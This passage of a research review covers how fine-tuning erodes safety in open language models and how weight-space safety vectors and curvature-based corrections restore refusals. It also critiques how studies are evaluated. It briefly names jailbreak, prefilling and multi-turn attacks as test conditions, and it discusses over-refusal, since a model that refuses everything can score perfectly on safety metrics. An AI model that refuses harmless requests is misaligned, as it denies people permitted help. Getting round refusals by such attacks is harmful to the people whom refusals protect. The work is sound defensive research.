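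The researchers also ruled out some simpler explanations. The weight results held for a small Llama model aligned with direct preference optimization, and no single layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B separated safety from learning. General knowledge stayed level on the two Qwen models they checked, and refusals of harmless requests stayed at or below about 6%. The study covers only linear subspaces, so safety might still be separable along a curved surface.

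### What this predicts for adding a vector

These experiments project a fine-tuning update. None of them adds a safety vector, which is a different operation:

$$\text{projection: }\theta_A+P\Delta\qquad\qquad\text{repair: }\theta_A+\Delta+\lambda v$$

Projection can only remove part of what the model learned, whereas restoration keeps the whole update and adds $v$ to it. Restoration can therefore succeed even if $v$ contains much besides safety, so the findings do not refute it. However, they imply that it will reduce the model's skill at the task, because a vector strong enough to change safety should also shift the weights along directions that matter for the task.

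Experiments on restoring safety only partly support Ponkshe and colleagues' claim that safety improves only with a proportional loss of skill. Plain addition of a safety vector lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one task by 38 points. In fully fine-tuned Llama 2 models, it removed most harmful responses with almost no loss of accuracy.

In their own results, the mathematics gain and the rise in harm do not shrink in strict proportion either. When they trained Llama 2 7B on the mixed data and kept a random half of the directions, the model retained about 60% of its gain in mathematics and 26% of its rise in harm. On Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 29% and 24%, so the trade-off varies by model.

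Thresholds are one possible explanation for why safety can be repaired with little loss of skill, as they are for merging. A small move may restore refusals, while skill may suffer only after a larger move in the same direction. Wu and colleagues' results for RESTA at different strengths fit this explanation. If it is right, the choice of coefficient matters as much as how specific the vector is to safety.

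The results for filtered vectors are harder to reconcile with full entanglement. LSSF kept the refusals that extra safety training had added to Llama 3.1 and removed the damage that training had done to the model's other skills. LSSF selects directions using the model's outputs during refusals, while Ponkshe and colleagues selected theirs by how far alignment had moved the weights. The two results can both be correct, because the largest weight changes are not necessarily the ones that matter for safety.

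### Curvature and the erosion of safety

Springer and colleagues (2026) propose a theory about weight space to explain why harmless fine-tuning damages safety. They argue that fine-tuning may start out at right angles to the directions that safety depends on but then bends towards them. Without this bending, an unrelated task should almost never touch those directions if they are only a few among billions.

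They measure safety by the probability that the model gives to ideal safe answers. For a small move $x$ away from the aligned model, the loss of safety is roughly $\tfrac12x^{\top}Fx$, where $F$ is the Fisher information, the same measure of sensitivity that IRR uses. A few directions have large values in $F$, and moving along them does most of the damage. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned model. After training for time $t$,

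$$\theta(t)-\theta_A\approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

The first term is a straight line. If $g$ is at right angles to the sensitive directions, this term does no harm. The second term appears because the gradient itself changes as the weights move, and it can point into the sensitive directions. With $\gamma$ for the strength of this effect, weighted by sensitivity, the loss of safety is at least about

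$$\frac12\Big(\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2\Big)^2=\frac{\gamma^2}{8}\,t^4$$

Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, which could explain why safety sometimes seems stable and then collapses.

Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable, but their argument applies only to early training, and only if the bending occurs. Their experiments confirm that a few directions dominate $F$. They did not measure the bending, which they say would take too much computation, so the fourth-power law remains theoretical.

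They also fine-tuned two small models on seven data sets. The table shows some of the results as average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B: LoRA, full | Llama 3.2 3B: LoRA, full |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07, 2.15 | 1.10, 1.77 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63, 3.42 | 1.10, 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92, 3.86 | 2.46, 3.65 |
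| Openly harmful answers | 4.55, 3.98 | 4.89, 4.51 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but the Llama model's harmfulness score was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA fine-tuning on each of two harmless data sets. The same 100 mathematics problems made the Qwen model far more harmful. Any theory of how fine-tuning erodes safety has to explain why the effect differs between models as well as between tasks.

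To predict the damage, Springer and colleagues calculated how strongly each update overlapped with the sensitive directions. This score separated most of the dangerous data sets from the harmless ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. They suggest that LoRA introduces new directions that the original measurement misses. This limits the score's use for safety vectors, since so many of the models people want to repair were fine-tuned with LoRA.

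Ponkshe and colleagues' findings are compatible with this theory. Springer and colleagues looked for directions that matter for safe answers but did not check whether they also matter for skill. If the sensitive directions rotate during training, as Springer and colleagues argue, a safety vector or filter made from the aligned model will fit less well after longer fine-tuning.

*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* also relates fragile training to curvature, using experiments on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Later training on pre-training data reversed an earlier fine-tune, and the curvature term mattered more when the fine-tuning had included less pre-training data.

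### Using curvature to repair a model

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) also work in weight space, using curvature to restore safety. They argue that fine-tuning moves safety to less influential parts of the weights rather than erasing it. As evidence, they correlated each model's losses on individual texts before and after fine-tuning. The correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.995 on harmful content and from −0.47 to 0.86 on five other kinds of text.

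The high correlations suggest that fine-tuning leaves the model's treatment of harmful text fairly orderly, so a small correction might be enough to restore safety. They don't show that safety survived, because correlation is unaffected by a shift that applies equally to all the texts. For Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned with LoRA, the correlation was 0.995, yet the harmful-response rate had risen from 1.4% to 25.5%.

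Their correction raises the loss on harmful examples and limits any increase on task examples. The step is

$$\Delta\theta=H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harmful}}$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the task loss. Dividing by the curvature makes the step small where the task is sensitive and large where it is not. If two weights have equal gradients of 1 but curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the first moves by 0.1 and the second by 10. In practice, Bach and colleagues approximate $H$, limit the size of the step and apply it to the LoRA weights.

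The table shows the effect on models fine-tuned on general instructions. A lower loss on the new task is better.

| Model | Harmful-response rate: aligned → fine-tuned → repaired | Loss on the new task | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% → 25.5% → 3.0% | 1.9 → 1.2 → 1.3 | 75.2 → 72.4 → 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% → 24.7% → 1.5% | 3.6 → 1.2 → 1.4 | 76.4 → 60.2 → 75.1 |
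| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% → 21.4% → 0.0% | 2.5 → 1.1 → 1.3 | 20.1 → 19.6 → 22.1 |

The repair removed roughly a tenth of what the models had learned on the new task, but it recovered most of the mathematical ability that Qwen had lost. It was less effective against a harder attack that starts the model's answer with non-refusing words. This attack succeeded 47% of the time on the aligned Llama 3.1, 78% after fine-tuning and 63% after the repair, so about half of the increase from fine-tuning remained.

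This method requires only a direction in the particular model that changes harmful answers and hardly affects the task, not a safety subspace. It finds that direction using gradients and examples of both harmful answers and the task, neither of which plain vector addition requires. Bach and colleagues caution that other pairs of goals may not be separable in this way.

### Drift back towards earlier training

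Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, attribute the erosion of safety alignment to a model's training history. Because pre-training is much longer than alignment, they picture the aligned model as a small displacement from the much more dominant pre-trained state. In their account, later training tends to pull the model back toward that state, even when the data is harmless.

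One study tested this in activation space. It defined a reversion direction that points back towards the model's earlier state and measured how closely the shift in activations from fine-tuning aligned with it. The cosine similarity was 0.43 after the first training step and 0.65 by step 20. All 24 measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions, but this is a fairly weak baseline because real activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions.

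Poppi and Lukas's intervention is more convincing. When they blocked movement along the reversion direction, harmfulness after fine-tuning fell from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance. Reversion therefore seems to cause much of the damage in their setting. They do not claim that this is the only safety direction, and the remaining 8.5% could have other causes.

This seems to conflict with AsFT. Poppi and Lukas found that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its earlier state, whereas Yang and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning moves it almost at right angles to the line between the aligned and base models. But one result concerns activations and the other concerns weights. A model with two weights shows how both can be true, if its only activation is the sum of the weights:

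| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned model | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Alignment changed only weight 1 and fine-tuning changed only weight 2, so the two changes are at right angles in weight space. But in activation space, fine-tuning exactly reversed the change that alignment had made.

The experiments also differ in their training data, since Yang and colleagues' published cosines come from training on harmful examples and Poppi and Lukas studied harmless ones. Measuring weights and activations in the same fine-tuned models would show whether any real disagreement remains. If the toy model is accurate, a safety vector can repair the damage without reversing the weight changes that caused it, as long as it moves the activations back to where alignment had put them.

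## Which open models have been tested, and can the results be compared?

Researchers have tested weight arithmetic for safety mostly on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In the table, "part-subtract" means mixing an aligned model with its base model, and "filtered" means a repair that changes only selected weights, directions or layers. The last column lists what the researchers tested besides skill.

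| Operation | Models | Billions of weights | Study | Year | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract | GPT-2 | 0.1 to 0.8 | Ilharco and colleagues | 2022 | Toxic text |
| Subtract | Llama 2 | 7 | Damirchi and colleagues | 2025 | Toxic text |
| Part-subtract | Llama 2 | 7 | Peng and colleagues | 2024 | Harmful requests |
| Part-subtract | Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | 8, 12 and others | Hu and colleagues | 2025 | Toxic text |
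| Add | Llama 2 | 7 | Bhardwaj and colleagues | 2024 | Harmful requests |
| Add | Llama 3 | 8 | *EnchTable* | 2025 | Harmful requests |
| Add | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 | 3 to 8 | Seth and colleagues | 2026 | Harmful requests |
| Add | Qwen3.5 and others | 4 and others | Lowet and Kurzeja | 2026 | Harmful requests |
| Merge with aligned model | Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 | 1.5 to 9 | Farn and colleagues | 2024 | Harmful requests |
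| Filtered | Llama 2, Mistral | 7 | Hazra and colleagues | 2024 | Harmful requests |
| Filtered | Llama 2, Llama 3 | 7 and 8 | Wu and colleagues | 2024 | Harmful requests |
| Filtered | TinyLlama and a chat model | 1.1 and 7 | Yi and colleagues | 2024 | Harmful requests |
| Filtered | Llama 2 and 3.1, Qwen2 and 2.5 | 7 and 8 | Djuhera and colleagues | 2025 | Harmful requests |
| Filtered | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | 3 to 14 | Zhou and colleagues | 2025 | Harmful requests |
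| Filtered | Llama 3.1, Qwen3 | 8 | *Layer-wise Swapping* | 2026 | Harmful requests |
| Transfer | Llama 2 | 13 | *Chat Vector* | 2023 | Harmful requests |
| Transfer | Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | 7 and 8 | MergeAlign | 2024 | Harmful requests |
| Transfer | Gemma 3 | 4 and 12 | *BYOL* | 2026 | Bias, toxic text |
| Transfer | Llama 3 and 3.1 | 8 and 70 | Cao and colleagues | 2025 | None |
| Transfer | Llama 3 and 3.1, OLMo 2 | 7 and 8 | Lin and colleagues | 2025 | None |
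| Transfer | Qwen3 | 8 and 30 | Cheng and colleagues | 2026 | None |

Meta's Llama models appear in at least 16 of the 21 rows, and Alibaba's Qwen models in nine. Both developers publish base and aligned checkpoints in small sizes, which suits academic budgets. Zhou and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, and Bhardwaj and colleagues leave Llama 2 70B to later work. One company aligned most of these models, so the evidence is less varied than the number of rows suggests.

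The largest fine-tuned model that any of these studies repaired is Qwen2.5 14B. Cao and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters but measured only skills.

Only Cheng and colleagues are known to have used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. They did not test its answers to harmful requests. A safety vector might work less well on such a model. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples may barely change experts that those examples seldom reach, so the resulting vector would have little effect there. Adding a vector could also change which experts the model uses.

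Some of the Qwen models in the table can write out their reasoning before answering. None of these studies appears to have judged the reasoning separately from the answer, though a repaired model could work through the harmful steps in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer.

The table includes three model families from 2025 and 2026: Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. None of the studies that repaired fine-tuned models appears to have used OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next, GLM-4.5, ByteDance's Seed-OSS or Ministral 3, all of which came out in the second half of 2025.

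### How safe are open models before any edit?

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion weights. It ranked the models by their worst results under several kinds of attack, averaged over five test sets. GPT-OSS, Qwen3-Next and Gemma 3 were the safest families. Seed-OSS, Mistral 7B v0.3 and a group of models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model were the least safe.

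Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama families. Results on a 7-billion-parameter model are therefore a poor guide to the safety of a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family, even before anyone fine-tunes or repairs it.

The survey also includes a good candidate for a repair test, a large reasoning model that DeepSeek built from a Llama 70B model. Its safety is damaged, and its close relatives are public. Under one mild attack, it gave harmful responses to 58.6% of AdvBench requests, compared with 7.9% for the aligned Llama 3.1 70B.

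Rankings like this depend on the test. Seth and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused 80.3% of harmful requests, Gemma 3 4B 70.1% and Qwen3 4B 65.5%. Li and colleagues placed the Gemma family near the top, but they used the 12B and 27B versions and measured worst-case results under attack.

Because models start from different levels, the same harmful-response rate after repair can be a full recovery for one model and a partial one for another. An obvious correction is to report the share of the damage that the repair undid. With $h$ for the harmful-response rate,

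$$\text{share restored}=\frac{h_{\text{fine-tuned}}-h_{\text{repaired}}}{h_{\text{fine-tuned}}-h_{\text{aligned}}}$$

The share of lost safety restored can be misleading when fine-tuning does little damage. In Seth and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics lowered its refusal rate by 2.8 points, and adding the vector raised it by 19.2 points, which works out to 686% restored. Papers therefore need to report the rates before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after adding the vector, as well as the share restored.

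### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked together

Each paper has its own way of turning a model's answers into a number:

| Study | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | GPT-4 | Share of judged answers that are unsafe |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | Share of answers labelled safe, reported as refusals |
| Ponkshe and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Average harm on a scale from 1 to 5 |
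| *Chat Vector* | GPT-3.5 | Share of answers that are unsafe |
| Seth and colleagues | A different judge for each test set | Average refusal rate over seven sets |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3Guard, nine votes | Share of responses with unsafe reasoning or an unsafe answer |

GPT-4 sometimes declined to judge an answer, and Bhardwaj and colleagues left those answers out. Their published figures allow a rough estimate of how many. On the 200 questions in AdversarialQA, they report a harmful-response rate of 24.71% for the LoRA mathematics model before repair. If GPT-4 had judged between 179 and 200 answers, no whole number of harmful answers would give that percentage, so it must have left at least 22 unjudged. The best fit is 43 harmful answers out of 174, with 26 unjudged. Depending on those 26, the rate over all 200 questions could be anywhere from 21.5% to 34.5%. Bhardwaj and colleagues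 say GPT-4 mostly declined to judge the same items each time, so their comparisons before and after repair are more reliable than the rates themselves.

Zhou and colleagues used two of the same question sets as Bhardwaj and colleagues, CATQA and HarmfulQA, but the two papers' scores can't be compared because Zhou and colleagues used a different judge and counted vague but harmless answers as refusals.

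An average harm score can't be converted into either kind of rate. Ponkshe and colleagues gave the aligned Llama 3.2 1B an average of 2.80. That could mean that 45% of its answers scored 5, the most harmful score, and the rest scored 1, or that 80% scored 3 and the rest scored 2.

For reasoning models, the measured rate of unsafe responses can also depend on whether reasoning is switched on and whether it is scored along with the answer. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3 32B on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests, many of them reworded to get past refusals. The model gave unsafe responses 7.0% of the time with reasoning off and 13.3% with it on, or 21.9% when unsafe reasoning also counted.

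The judge can also be inconsistent. When Li and colleagues had Qwen3Guard judge one properly refused request several times, it labelled the reasoning unsafe about one time in ten, so they took the majority of nine votes. If the votes were independent, that would cut the error for such a request to about one in a thousand, but voting can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

Testing methods on the same models can change which ones look good. AsFT and Lisa restored or preserved safety well in the papers described earlier. But in Seth and colleagues' comparison, they were among several training methods that barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not carry over to other model families. The three best repairs that edit a finished model's weights had refusal rates within 0.3 percentage points of each other over eight combinations of model and task. Some of the large gaps between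 methods in other papers may therefore come from differences in set-up.

### A model that refuses everything

A model gets a higher refusal rate whenever it refuses, whether or not it should. Suppose three models each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous. One model is careful, another refuses everything, and the third writes only nonsense.

| | Careful | Refuses everything | Writes nonsense |
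|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Harmful requests given an unsafe answer | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average harm score, from 1 to 5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| Harmless requests answered usefully | 95 | 0 | 0 |

The model that refuses everything scores perfectly on all three safety measures, and the one that writes nonsense scores perfectly on two, but only the last row shows that both are useless.

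Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, then added a safety vector at full strength to restore its safety. The model's refusal rate fell to 13.5% and its score on medical questions fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Scoring such a model by its refusals would reveal a problem, but scoring it only by unsafe content might not.

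With better-chosen settings, the same method partly repaired the model:

| Version | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Vector added, coefficient 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA, coefficient 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

Researchers who tune their own method but run a rival's at a single setting can produce almost any ranking. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with RESTA has this weakness, because they ran RESTA only at twice its usual coefficient.

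Few studies check how often a repaired model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal). Hazra and colleagues measured this with XSTest, and Lowet and Kurzeja found a clear increase in over-refusal. Seth and colleagues score harmless but alarming-sounding requests separately from their average safety score, so that a model can't raise that score by refusing them. Bhardwaj and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and *Chat Vector* report no over-refusal test.

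XSTest scores from different papers can't always be compared. The test contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Hazra and colleagues report how often models refuse the harmless prompts, whereas Li and colleagues report how often models respond unsafely to the harmful ones. Lower is better on both measures, but a model that refused every prompt would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

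### Attacks, long conversations and later training

More studies have tried adversarial prompts. Wu and colleagues tested repaired models with five kinds of jailbreak, and Seth and colleagues' seven test sets include some adversarial prompts. Zhou and colleagues used jailbreak prompts only on the aligned model after extra safety training, not on the fine-tuned models they repaired. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

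Long conversations have had much less attention. Lowet and Kurzeja tested attacks that build up over several turns, but Seth and colleagues exclude such attacks from their comparison. *Chat Vector* includes one multi-turn conversation, which shows that the model could retain an earlier instruction but doesn't test its safety.

No study in the table appears to have fine-tuned a repaired model again and then measured its safety. Seth and colleagues name this as an open question. It matters to anyone who updates a model regularly, because if further harmless training undoes the repair, they would have to repeat and retest it after each update.

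### Designing a fair test

A fair test would apply every method to the same damaged checkpoints. The models should come from at least three developers and include one with more than 30 billion weights, a mixture-of-experts model and a reasoning model. Each model should be fine-tuned on several harmless tasks, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues come closest, with four models, up to five tasks and shared tests. But they trained each model for one epoch with LoRA at fixed settings, and each result comes from a single run. They also caused all the damage themselves, so they don't know whether their advice applies to a model that someone else fine-tuned.

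Researchers should give every method the same number of trials for choosing its settings. The trial questions should not appear in the final test or in the data used to produce the safety vector. Researchers should fix the selection rule in advance, for example by taking the safest setting that keeps at least 90% of the skill gained in fine-tuning. The comparison should include merging with the original aligned model and, as in Ilharco and colleagues' control, adding a random vector of the same magnitude as the safety vector.

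One judge should sort all the answers into refusals, useful safe answers, harmful answers and unusable text. People should check a sample without knowing which method produced each answer. Unusable text should include answers in the wrong language, which affected many of the *Chat Vector* results. Researchers should report any answers the judge declines to label instead of dropping them.

The main result should show over-refusal and skill next to safety. A simple summary of the first two is

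$$J=R_{\text{harmful}}-R_{\text{harmless}}$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate on each kind of request. The careful model above scores 85 points, and the other two score zero. Both rates should still appear, because a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and no harmless ones has the same $J$ as one that refuses 100% and 40%. Skill needs its own column, covering both the new task and general ability, since a model can refuse the right requests and still answer everything else badly.

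The test sets also need about 430 questions per model to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harmful-response rates of 5% and 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. Several of the sets in these papers have 200 or fewer. Researchers should run each fine-tune at least three times, because two runs on the same data can reduce safety by different amounts.

The researchers should then repeat the measurements with jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, and again after fine-tuning each repaired model on new harmless data.
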